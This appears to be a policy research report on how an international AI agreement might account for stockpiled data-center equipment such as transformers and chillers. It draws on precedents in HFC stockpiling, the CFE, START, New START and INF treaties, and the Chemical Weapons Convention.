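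The agency learned all this from reports that companies filed in 2015, after the gas had arrived. Part of the increase may come from better reporting. The number of companies submitting data tripled, mostly because equipment importers had to report for the first time, but the agency thinks the new rules may also have alerted some gas importers to a reporting duty they already had. Cooling Post's *EC must act over HFC "stockpile"* reports that an industry group, the European Fluorocarbons Technical Committee, asked for checks on all the import data.

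Stockpiled hydrofluorocarbons kept prices low through 2015 and 2016 and began to run down by 2017, according to the European Commission's *Availability of hydrofluorocarbons on the Union market* (2020). Companies then stocked up again before a steep cut in 2018. Poland found that firms there had stored four times the country's annual consumption. Across the EU, refillable gas bottles became scarce because customers were keeping them full instead of returning them.

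Prices were a less reliable sign of stockpiling. By early 2018 some HFCs cost 6 to 13 times as much as before the phase-down, and then prices fell. Some companies attributed the fall to stockpiles and others to smuggling.

Importers also stockpiled import authorizations. From 2017, anyone importing equipment already filled with HFCs needed authorization from a quota holder. By 2018 these importers held 2.5 times as much authorization in reserve as they used that year. Reserving production slots similarly gives a transformer buyer a claim on future supply without having to store equipment.

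American companies had a year's notice. Congress passed the HFC phase-down law on December 27, 2020, and the limits began on January 1, 2022. *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026), a draft report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, puts net supply (production plus imports minus exports) at 314 in 2019, 309 in 2020 and 461 in 2021, in units roughly equal to millions of tons of carbon dioxide. American production fell from 228 in 2020 to 188 in 2021, so on these figures net imports more than tripled, from 81 to 273.

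Much of that gas may still be in storage. At the end of 2022, companies held 380, about 1.4 times that year's limit on consumption. At the end of 2025 they held 279, about 1.5 times that year's lower limit. Some of this is ordinary working stock, and the data begin only at the end of 2022, so the amount bought to beat the limits is unknown. EPA thinks companies may have used stored gas to meet demand above the limits in 2024 and 2025, but it can't predict when they will use the rest or whether they hold the right gases.

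In the American program, EPA also had to decide which past years would count toward companies' allowances. It bases most allowances on each company's production and consumption from 2011 to 2019. Consumption here is nearly the same measure as net supply. Judge Pan (2025) recounts in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* that when EPA considered adding 2020 and 2021, it worried that companies aware of the coming law had inflated their volumes. Its final rule excluded those years for other reasons, including the pandemic and the risk of disrupting the market. The importer IGas (2024) argued in its brief that EPA had no evidence of stockpiling in 2020. The national totals give this argument some support, because net supply was slightly lower in 2020 than in 2019 and the surge came in 2021. The court upheld the rule in August 2025.

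An AI agreement that allotted data-center capacity in proportion to past holdings would reward early buying in the same way. It would also discourage concealment, because a party would get no allotment for equipment it didn't declare.

### Tanks moved beyond the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it on November 19, 1990, after about two years of talks. It required them to destroy or convert most equipment above the limits, but only within that area.

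An official American history of the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives Soviet figures for three of the five categories. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks, 42,400 artillery pieces and 57,800 armored vehicles in the treaty area. The day before signature it declared 20,694, 13,828 and 29,348, about 78,000 fewer in total. Soviet forces had destroyed, exported or converted some of the missing equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* estimates that Soviet forces had moved some 57,000 pieces east of the Urals.

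Moscow was open about moving weapons to Asia. The chief of the Soviet general staff described the move at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and the foreign minister sent the American secretary of state detailed figures on October 13. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported a week before the signing that tens of thousands of weapons had gone there. The Soviet declaration still surprised many diplomats when the parties exchanged data in Vienna. The number of Soviet sites open to routine inspection had also dropped, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

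American officials first told President Bush that the Soviet figures were short by 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, US intelligence had cut that estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. The first US estimate was roughly ten times too high, and for two months it put the treaty at risk even though the Soviet figures did not violate it.

A separate dispute was harder to settle. According to FAS, the Soviet army had reassigned 6,289 items to naval infantry, coastal defense, civil defense and missile units, and claimed that the treaty did not cover them. In February 1991 the United States said it would not submit the treaty for ratification until Moscow conceded.

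That June, Moscow agreed to count the naval and coastal equipment against its limits and to make equivalent cuts elsewhere. In the separate *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. It also promised that the destruction would leave enough visible evidence for other countries' satellites to confirm it.

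The pledge covered 14,500 pieces, about a quarter of the equipment that had been moved. Russia missed deadlines in 1995 and 2000 and finished in 2003. The Arms Control Association notes that the relocation broke no commitment, although NATO thought it went against the spirit of the talks. The other states won concessions because they had not yet ratified the treaty and could still refuse to. They would have had much less to bargain with if the dispute had come after the treaty took effect.

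An AI agreement that only some countries join would have a boundary like the treaty's eastern one. Before the agreement took effect, an owner could openly and legally move transformers to a country outside it, where its inspectors couldn't go.

### Utilities and tariffs

American utilities stockpiled small pole-mounted transformers in 2022 and 2023 because the units were hard to get, not because a rule was coming. Wood Mackenzie says these stocks later greatly reduced demand on manufacturers and let them shorten their lead times. No public figure shows how many of these transformers the utilities bought, and the stockpiling became clear mainly afterward, when orders slowed.

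A proposed federal efficiency standard may have given utilities another reason to buy early, since it would have required a different core material in nearly 95% of transformers. Wood Mackenzie does not link the proposal to early buying, and the final rule in 2024 was much milder.

There is little evidence on whether buyers rushed to get electrical equipment before tariffs. American companies rushed many other imports into the country in early 2025, before the tariffs announced that April, but large transformers are hard to get quickly. At the average wait of 128 weeks, a power transformer ordered on the day of the November 2024 election would arrive in April 2027. The only units buyers could get early were those already in stock or nearly finished, so a tariff with a few months' notice would mostly produce a rush of orders. A treaty that took years to negotiate would leave time for deliveries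 as well.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Warning | Size of the surge | How it came to light | How long the stock lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 16 months from the Entity List to the cutoff | Over 2 million base-station chips; about 10 million top phone chips | Supplier sources, company accounts | About two years for phone chips |
| HBM for China | Four months from the leak to the rule | A reported 7 million in the last month | Unnamed sources in the press | Unclear; shortages reported since |
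| European HFCs | Eight months | Imports up 90% | Company reports filed the next year | About two years |
| American HFCs | One year | Net supply up 49% | Import and production data | At least part may remain after four years |
| Soviet weapons | About two years of talks | About 57,000 moved | Soviet announcements and declarations | Pledged cuts finished in 2003 |
| Pole-top transformers | None; a shortage | Not published | Orders slackened later | Not published |

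These are cases that people noticed and wrote about, so we can't use them to estimate how often buyers ignore an approaching rule. They do show that large organizations will spend heavily on a precaution when the goods are available, and that a few months is enough time to stock up on goods already in production.

Huawei could use each chip only once, and refrigerant leaks away or goes into new machines. But transformers, like tanks, remain usable for decades, so if a state stored equipment for a hidden data center, a verifier could not simply wait for the stock to run out.

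### What a rush of orders would look like in a tight market

Refrigerant imports could nearly double in a year because foreign factories were able to supply more gas. Transformer factories with full order books can't increase supply that quickly, so a sudden wave of orders would change deliveries very little at first and would mainly lead to longer waits, higher prices and larger deposits. A verifier who watched only shipments could miss the wave of orders for a year or more.

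Lead times give a rough measure of such a wave of orders. In the second quarter of 2025, the average American wait for three-phase pad-mounted transformers rose from 30 weeks to 46. If factories kept working at the same rate, they shipped 13 weeks of output while the queue grew by 16, so customers ordered 29 weeks of output in a 13-week quarter, more than twice what the factories made. Orders could have been much lower, since quoted waits also rise when a factory loses output or its managers become more cautious.

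That quarter included the April tariff announcements and continued data center growth, and lead times can't distinguish their effects. If AI talks became serious, lead times might show a general rush but not who caused it. Cloud companies might order early simply because they feared others would.

Chiller lead times were 20 to 43 weeks in 2026, so a surge in orders could be delivered within a year. This makes chiller shipments a better early signal than transformer shipments, at least for sites that need chillers. But refrigerant rules, which restrict the gases new cooling equipment may use, can also lead buyers who prefer the older type to order before the deadline.

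One stockpile would be tiny compared with any of these movements. The United States adds roughly 10 GW of data centers a year, and equipment for a 156 MW site is 1.6% of that. Estimates of additions in 2026 range from 8 to 12 GW, so even equipment for ten hidden sites, 1.6 GW, would be less than the gap between the low and high estimates. The refrigerant surges were visible because many companies acted at once. A single careful buyer would show up in aggregate figures only if it made up a large part of the market. Huawei was that large, with an estimated 8 or 9% of world demand for semiconductors, and TSMC's executives still wondered whether the market was growing.

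### Telling a stockpile from an early order

When placed, an order for a stockpile can be identical to an order for a late-starting project. Wood Mackenzie reports that transformer buyers commonly commit to purchases years ahead with only general details such as voltage and capacity, then confirm exact specifications with the manufacturer about 16 weeks before production. Developers also reserve production slots before choosing a site, so an order without an address is weak evidence of stockpiling.

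The 16-week meeting is a better time to ask where a transformer will go. By then, a developer with a real project usually knows which substation it will connect to and has applied to the utility for power. A missing address would not prove stockpiling, because utilities and brokers buying spares would not have one either. But it would narrow the list of possible stockpilers, and the supplier would already have the answer on file.

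Spending is a weaker sign of stockpiling here than it was with Huawei, because the large transformers for one site cost too little to stand out in the accounts of a cloud company or a ministry.

Later orders can also help show what some stockpiles are for. Utilities that had filled their yards with pole-top transformers bought fewer afterward because they were drawing on their own supplies. An owner saving equipment for a hidden site would have no reason to cut back, since the declared sites would still need the same purchases. A dip in orders therefore points to ordinary stockpiling, but a verifier should not be reassured by steady orders.

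Early orders differ from a stockpile most clearly in how long the equipment stays unused, because they usually go into a building within months of delivery. The world adds about 20 GW of data centers a year, equivalent to some 130 sites like the 100,000-H100 example. Suppose, as a guess, that a tenth of this equipment is still uninstalled a year after delivery because projects run late. A verifier who asked about all uninstalled equipment delivered more than a year ago would then find the equivalent of 13 delayed sites for each year's deliveries, plus any real stockpile. Inspectors could visit that many, although the equipment would be spread over more places than this figure suggests.

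The test is harder to apply to companies that keep a rolling inventory, because they always have equipment in storage even if each unit leaves quickly. The verifier would need to track their total stock as well as the age of each unit, and ask the reason for any increase in the total.

Both checks need delivery dates, and the relevant deliveries would have happened before anyone had to report them. EPA's figures for stored refrigerant begin a year after its limits took effect, so the agency can't tell how much of it companies stockpiled before the limits began. Manufacturers' records go back further, but a verifier could rely on seeing them only if the agreement set a look-back date early enough to cover the years of negotiation.

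## How START counted the weapons each side already had

American and Soviet negotiators faced a large version of this problem, because both countries had been building long-range nuclear missiles for about thirty years before they agreed to cut them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in July 1991, would have meant little if neither side knew how many weapons the other already had. The treaty's text, which the U.S. State Department published as *START Treaty*, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, to be reached seven years after entry into force. A deployed missile is one that sits in a launcher, ready to fire. The treaty also had rules for missiles in storage, which are the closest parallel to transformers in a warehouse.

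### What each side had to report

The starting count is in a data annex called the Memorandum of Understanding. According to an official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, each country listed the number, type and location of its land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers and launchers, along with the plants, depots and bases that served them. Each country also gave technical data on every type, which the other side could check by measuring an example. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* specifies map coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or within about two kilometers.

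Both sides also listed items that the limits did not cover. For example, missiles already on display in museums were exempt, but the annex still recorded their number and locations, so an inspector who came across one could look it up.

All the figures were for a single day, September 1, 1990. The two governments chose that date late that year, after it had passed, so neither could rearrange its forces to make the figures look better. According to the commentary, they chose it to leave enough time to exchange and study the data before signing. The Soviet Union reported 2,500 deployed missiles and bombers for that day, and the United States reported 2,246.

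Fixing the date early also left a record of what each side got rid of before the treaty was ready. One Soviet submarine carried 12 launchers of an old type on September 1, and the Soviet navy destroyed them before the signing. They stayed on the list, and the commentary says they would be removed only in the first update after the treaty took effect. Anyone comparing the original list with the update could see that 12 launchers were gone and ask what had happened to them.

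According to the commentary, the parties included most data without agreeing that they were correct, so that either could challenge a number later. A government that doubted the other side's figures could therefore sign first and investigate afterward.

### From signature to the first inspections

Exchanging data before the treaty took effect let each government compare the other's figures with its own intelligence while it could still refuse to ratify. NATO countries used the same leverage in the dispute over Soviet tanks. The early exchange also showed what each side had to fix before then. The Soviet Union reported 37 fixed test launchers, and the treaty allowed 25 from its first day, so it knew it had to destroy 12.

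The parties had to start some preparation before ratification, so they agreed to apply part of the data annex provisionally, for 12 months at a time. This allowed them to exchange photographs and scale diagrams of the sites that inspectors would visit. They also agreed to show each other examples of their weapons before the treaty took effect, which gave American experts a chance to check the technical data.

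The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before START had taken effect. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States* explains that the treaty could not take effect until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had ratified it and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the time it did, the original figures were more than four years old, and the parties had to replace them within 30 days.

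| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1, 1990 | Day that the first set of data describes |
| July 31, 1991 | Signature, with the data attached |
| December 5, 1994 | Entry into force; new data due within 30 days |
| January 1995 | American monitors start work at two missile plants |
| March 1, 1995 | Baseline inspections begin and run for 120 days |
| Every six months afterward | Complete update of the data |
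| December 5, 2009 | START expires |

During the baseline inspections, each side visited the other's declared sites to check that the number and type of items matched the list. Carey (1995), a reporter for the US Information Agency, wrote that the plan covered 71 sites in the former Soviet Union and 38 in the United States. American teams therefore had to inspect a new site about every 40 hours for four months. They could plan this because the list gave the sites' locations.

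Afterward, each side had to report any change in its data within five days. It also had to notify the other when it moved certain weapons, through a communications center that was open around the clock and had to acknowledge each message within an hour. Each side could make up to 15 inspections a year to check the updated data, in addition to other inspections, such as those to count the warheads on a missile.

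Missiles on trucks or trains were harder to count than missiles in silos, which stay in place and can be photographed by satellite. The director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American inspections, said in a Pentagon briefing that this is why the United States also counted mobile missiles as they left the factory. The agency's successor, DTRA, describes the monitoring in its fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. Up to 30 monitors worked in shifts at the gates of the Votkinsk plant in Russia. They measured every vehicle that came out, looked inside any that was large enough to hold a missile, and recorded the identification number on each missile. A second post at Pavlograd in Ukraine closed in May 1995, after less than five months. Russia had the right to monitor a plant in Utah but never used it, and the right lapsed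 in 2001 after the United States stopped making missiles there.

All these inspections took place at sites that the owner had listed. The treaty also allowed inspections of suspect sites, to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles there, but the two sides had named the eligible sites in advance, including three in the United States. START gave inspectors no automatic right to enter an undeclared warehouse, so each side had to rely on satellites and spies to find any. The treaty barred both sides from using concealment to impede the satellites.

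### Missiles in storage

START set an overall cap on spare missiles only for mobile launchers, at 250 for each side. This is probably because a spare silo missile is of little use without an empty silo, and silos were already on the list and visible from space. A spare mobile missile needs only a truck. Stored transformers can resemble either kind of missile, depending on the size of the site they are for. A site with 100,000 H100s still needs a large building and a grid connection, which are hard to hide, but an ordinary commercial building might be enough for 1,000.

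The treaty restricted where each side could keep its stored missiles, whether or not it capped their number. They could be only in certain kinds of declared facility, such as depots, repair shops, factories and test ranges, or in transit between them for no more than 30 days. Each side could have at most 50 storage and repair facilities for missiles. A depot also had to be at least 100 kilometers from any base that used the type of missile it held, so a rush to load spares would have involved long journeys by road or rail.

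The location rule made a verifier's work much easier. If American intelligence had found a missile in an unlisted shed, it would not have needed to prove why the missile was there, because the missile's presence alone would have broken the treaty. Keeping a transformer in a shed breaks no rule today, and its owner doesn't have to explain why it is there.

A country might also have tried to avoid the count by storing missiles in pieces, so for missiles kept in stages, the treaty counted each first stage as a missile. It also counted each launch canister (the sealed tube that some missiles travel in) as containing a missile from the day it left the factory until the owner fired the missile or removed it for destruction. A rule for transformers would need to specify which part counts as a transformer, since a manufacturer can ship the oil, bushings and cooling fans separately from the main tank.

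### New START and the end of the inspections

The United States and Russia signed START's successor, New START, in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It required an identification number on every long-range missile and heavy bomber, whether deployed or in storage, while START had required one only on mobile missiles. The two countries used these numbers in their notifications.

If each side reports only totals, inspectors who find 40 missiles at a depot that reported 40 can confirm only that the count is right. The owner could have brought in a hidden missile the week before to replace one it had moved elsewhere. If each missile has its own identifying number, the inspectors can see that one of the 40 is not on the list. Over several years, the notifications also record each missile's history from the factory to its destruction.

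Each side could make 18 inspections a year, eight of them reserved for sites that held only non-deployed weapons, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Both sides used all 18 in 2011. *New START expires*, an article on the Uzbek news site buzb.uz, reports more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications over ten years. The inspection figure is plausible, because 36 inspections a year by the two sides together over the nine years before the pandemic would make 324.

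New START had no special round of baseline inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* says the United States already had the data it needed from START inspections between 1994 and 2009. The gap between the two treaties was only 14 months.

The next gap in inspections will be longer. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia suspended inspections and its data exchanges in February 2023. The United States then withheld its own data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that American officials saw no sign of a large Russian buildup beyond the limits, but for three years in a row could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

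New START expired on February 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (February 2026) noted that, for the first time in decades, nothing legally limited the two arsenals, and that no talks were under way. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year without verification, but Washington apparently did not reply before the deadline. An American official told a disarmament conference the next day that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, according to RFE/RL.

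Any new treaty would therefore need a new baseline, since the last inspections took place in 2020. Records of electrical equipment would go out of date faster. If a party stopped reporting deliveries for three years, the other parties would not know how much equipment its factories had made in that time. At today's pace, the United States alone adds about 30 GW of data centers in three years.

### The SS-23 missiles that nobody declared

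The most direct warning about transfers before a treaty comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, before START. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-23. Moscow declared 239 SS-23s, and American inspectors watched Soviet crews destroy them all, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). On February 23, 1990, the Bush administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had eliminated every missile in this class.

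Within days an East German newspaper reported that the country still had some. American satellites then spotted a launcher and a transporter there, but no missiles. On March 7 the East German government admitted to having 24 missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990). Later that month Soviet officials said they had also sent missiles to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, 24 for each country, and dates the transfers to about two years before the treaty.

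Those 72 were 23% of the 311 missiles in Soviet and allied hands. The American government had no independent estimate good enough to reveal the gap. In *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), Henry Hyde complained that a Pentagon report had put the Soviet inventory at "over 75", and that Washington had then readily accepted a Soviet figure of 200, which rose to 239 by the time the treaty took effect. He wrote that even in September 1990, estimates of the missiles in Eastern Europe had swung from 100 to fewer than 50. Hyde was the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee and a sceptic about arms control, but the later count supports his main point.

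Moscow argued that it had done nothing illegal, because it had given the missiles away before signing and the three new owners had not joined the treaty. Ronald Lehman, the head of the American arms control agency, told a Senate committee that he could not call the missiles illegal, but "we didn't know they were there, so they were covert." Washington accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith. During the talks, Soviet diplomats had insisted that West Germany give up about 70 American-made missiles, and West Germany had promised to destroy them. Both sides therefore knew that allies could own banned missiles, but the Soviet side did not mention the ones its own allies had. Some American officials thought that the Soviet bureaucracy had lost track of the missiles.

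The missiles became known because communist rule in East Germany was collapsing and the new leaders were willing to talk. The United States could not point to a treaty breach, so it could only ask the owners to destroy them. Germany and the Czech Republic did. In 1997, seven years after the discovery, Bulgaria and Slovakia still had missiles, fewer than ten each, and were refusing to destroy them, citing cost, security and the environment.

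The INF Treaty required each side to list the missiles it had, but not to account for every SS-23 it had ever made, so the Soviet Union could stay silent about the transfers without violating the treaty. A full accounting would have required it to report the transfers or commit a violation by submitting a false figure. The equivalent for transformers would be a duty to report past deliveries and sales as well as current stock. Without that duty, a state that had already moved equipment to a country outside the agreement could still file an accurate declaration. Moscow had at least announced the weapons it moved beyond the Urals, which left time to bargain.

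Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification systems used for the INF Treaty, START and New START. This is true of the INF Treaty partly because its terms did not cover the 72 SS-23 missiles that remained in Eastern Europe after inspectors had done everything the treaty required.

### Which conditions hold for transformers, switchgear and chillers

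START's counting worked because the weapons were few and large, came from a small number of factories and sat mostly at sites both sides already knew. Most launchers were visible by satellite. Missiles also had no civilian use, so nobody could claim that one was a private purchase.

The table compares these conditions with the equipment in the world's data centers. The equipment counts scale up the 100,000-H100 example to 114 GW of installed capacity, and the entries on makers are rough judgments.

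| | Soviet missiles and bombers, 1990 | Power transformers | Unit transformers | Switchgear | Chillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many | 2,500 | About 1,500 of 80 MVA | About 60,000 | About 60,000 switchboards and 18,000 medium-voltage breakers | About 18,000 of 1,500 tons |
| The same items elsewhere | None | Tens of thousands on the American grid alone | Very many, in factories, shops and solar farms | In every large building | In hospitals, offices and factories |
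| Makers | A few state plants | Dozens of companies | Hundreds | Few for breakers, many for cabinets | Few for the largest machines, many for small ones |
| Visible to satellites once installed | Mostly | Yes | Usually, beside the building | Rarely | Air-cooled machines and cooling towers |
| Known storage sites | Yes, by treaty | Some utility reserves | No | No | No |

Power transformers come closest to meeting START's conditions. The number in data centers is similar to the number of weapons START covered, and each one is too heavy to move without a special truck or railcar. Utilities also know where the working ones are. But to count the stored ones, a verifier has to separate them from the much larger number that belong to the grid. Unit transformers, switchboards and small chillers fail nearly every condition, and a verifier could at best sample them.

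Satellites are of little help in finding any of the four in storage. They were no better at seeing missiles inside a depot, but START included a list of depots that inspectors could visit.

START could also tolerate larger errors than an AI agreement could. An extra 16 missiles and bombers, or 1% of the 1,600 deployed, would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each. Hyde objected that the Reagan administration had settled for a standard that required the United States to catch only violations big enough to threaten that balance, and to catch them in time to respond. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would have two or three power transformers, about 0.2% of the 1,500 in the table. A count as accurate as START's might therefore satisfy both governments and still miss the site.

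New START's numbering is the easiest part of the system to copy. Large transformers, breakers and chillers already leave the factory with a serial number on a metal plate, and manufacturers keep test reports under that number. Watching factory gates would also be practical for the largest units, since a plant like Siemens Energy's in North Carolina would ship only about one a week. But there are far more transformer plants than the two missile plants that American monitors watched in 1995, and gate monitors, like any check on new sales, would miss existing stock.

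Baker also describes a nuclear inspection system that did much worse. International inspectors, who check that countries are not diverting nuclear fuel to weapons, at first concentrated on the facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while it was being inspected. Uranium has civilian uses, as transformers do, so nuclear inspections are a closer precedent than missile counts for equipment that thousands of ordinary companies own. Chemicals are a closer precedent still, and their verifiers depend on declarations by industry.

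## How the Chemical Weapons Convention accounts for past production and holdings

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are ordinary industrial goods. For example, one chemical used to make inks and dyes is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The treaty therefore has to account for both weapons in military depots and materials that thousands of companies legally own. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

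### What a state must declare in its first 30 days

Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each state 30 days from the date the treaty binds it to declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, their location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. The state must also declare any weapons on its territory that belong to another country, so a stock can't go unreported because the owner and the host each leave it to the other.

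START's data annex described holdings on a single day, while the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers activity since January 1, 1946. A state must declare every plant that has made or filled chemical weapons since then, including plants it no longer has, and every laboratory or test site that it used mainly to develop them. It must also declare any chemical weapons or equipment for making them that it has sent abroad or received, directly or indirectly, since 1946. The INF Treaty had no such clause, so Moscow did not have to declare the SS-23s it had given its allies.

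The 1946 date is 47 years before states began signing the convention, so no government could have moved its weapons early to stay outside the period. Under separate rules for older weapons, states must report those made before 1925, and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too far to use, with whatever information they have. They may leave out weapons that they buried on their own land before 1977 and never dug up, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. Recovering these would be dangerous and of little use, but a state with a gap in its records could claim that the missing weapons were buried or dumped, which would be hard to disprove. An owner of transformers could similarly claim to have sold them for scrap copper years ago.

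If a plant made certain industrial chemicals for weapons at any time since 1946, the state must report the dates, the quantity and, if known, where the chemical went. Inspectors can use these reports to check the state's current holdings, which should equal what the plants made minus what the state used, destroyed or gave away. An equipment balance relies on the same calculation, which is only as reliable as the oldest records it uses.

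Thirty days is enough time to file declarations only if a government has prepared. The original parties had more than four years between the first signatures and entry into force, and some still missed the deadline. The United States filed its industry declarations in 2000, about three years late, because Congress did not pass the law requiring companies to report until October 1998.

### Chemicals with ordinary uses

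Under the OPCW's text of the treaty's definitions, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient of one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, extends the treaty's central ban to chemicals that no list could sensibly include. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the treaty's lists, and water companies buy it by the tankload. But chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon, and *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that attackers used it in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018.

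The treaty's ban depends on what a chemical is for, which isn't enough for a company to know what to report, so the treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin, that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have few peaceful uses. A state may make at most one tonne of these a year in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in very large quantities.

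Companies report to a national authority, an office in their own government that passes the information to the OPCW. The treaty's verification annex sets the thresholds for the less dangerous chemicals. *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the rules for Schedule 2, and FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives those for Schedule 3. *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, on the same US site, covers unlisted organic chemicals.

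| Chemicals | Example | Site must report above | Site open to routine inspection above | Past years in first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, one specially marked agent | BZ, which disables people | 1 kg a year | 10 kg | Three |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Three |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Three |
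| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | One |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Glyphosate, a weedkiller | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | One |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | One |

The reporting threshold rises 200,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, and in most rows it is well below the inspection threshold. For Schedule 2, the reporting threshold is one-tenth of the level at which the OPCW may inspect (UK government, 2025). Inspectors therefore have a list of sites that are too small to visit routinely but close enough to the inspection threshold to be worth knowing about.

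Ordinary companies have to declare a much shorter period of past activity than weapons programs do. A Schedule 2 plant's first declaration covers the three previous calendar years. For the original parties, those were 1994 to 1996, after the treaty was signed in January 1993. A company that had imported heavily during the negotiations and then stopped would have reported nothing unusual. Only plants that had made the chemical for weapons, in any quantity, had to report back to 1946.

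The rules for companies also cover activity rather than stock. A Schedule 2 site reports how much of a chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, but not how much it holds, and a warehouse that only stores the chemical is not a declarable plant. The treaty therefore misses stocks of chemicals with civilian uses, just as a verifier who tracks only transformer sales would miss transformers already in storage. This gap matters less for chemicals, because turning a stored ingredient into a weapon takes a plant, which the treaty covers, while a stored transformer only needs to be installed.

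Trade figures can fill part of the gap because two governments report each shipment, but their figures often differ. According to the World Trade Organization, the parties to the convention had no agreed meaning for "import" and "export". In 2008, eleven years after the treaty took effect, they decided that for declarations an import means the physical movement of the goods. An agreement that tracked transformers would need a similar definition before the first reports came in, or the verifier would spend years investigating differences caused by customs paperwork.

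### How inspectors test the reports

At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors check that the plant's output matches its declaration and that nobody has diverted the chemical. They can look at records, take samples and stay for up to 96 hours. Checks are lighter at Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals. A computer picks these sites at random, with weights for geography and risk. The state gets five days' notice, the visit lasts at most 24 hours, and inspectors see records only if both sides agree that this would help. Their main task is to confirm that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

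The treaty also caps these lighter visits at three per state each year, plus one for every 20 sites the state has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A state reaches the maximum at 340 sites. In a country with 1,000, a site would be visited at most once every 50 years on average.

OPCW (2014) reports that inspectors visited 229 industrial sites in 2013 and spent about 12 person-days on each. OPCW (2019) reports 241 industry inspections in 2018. Inspections on this scale can deter companies from lying and catch some that do, but they cannot confirm a country's totals. The accuracy of those totals depends mainly on national authorities making companies report honestly, which works less well when the government itself is under suspicion.

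### What Syria left out

Syria joined the treaty in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria sent provisional lists on September 19 and October 2, then a formal declaration on October 23, which OPCW staff had helped it prepare (OPCW 2023). The declaration covered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*, an expert's blog post from that year, called this a third more than outsiders had assumed. The declaration was still incomplete.

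The first evidence against Syria's declaration came from laboratory samples. According to the Middle East website Al-Bab (2020), Syria declared four chemical agents and added a fifth after talks with the OPCW. Almost three years after those talks began, inspectors had found traces of four more that Syria had "not yet adequately explained". In April 2014 the OPCW had set up a Declaration Assessment Team to go through the gaps with Syrian officials, who repeatedly amended the declaration. In 2018, work on Syria took about a fifth of the OPCW's inspector time.

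The member states eventually gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it had and resolve 19 outstanding issues, according to Al-Bab (2025). Syria missed the deadline, and in 2021 they suspended its voting rights. Ten years after Syria's first declaration, the OPCW still said it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. Inspectors knew that something was missing but did not have the weapons or know where they were.

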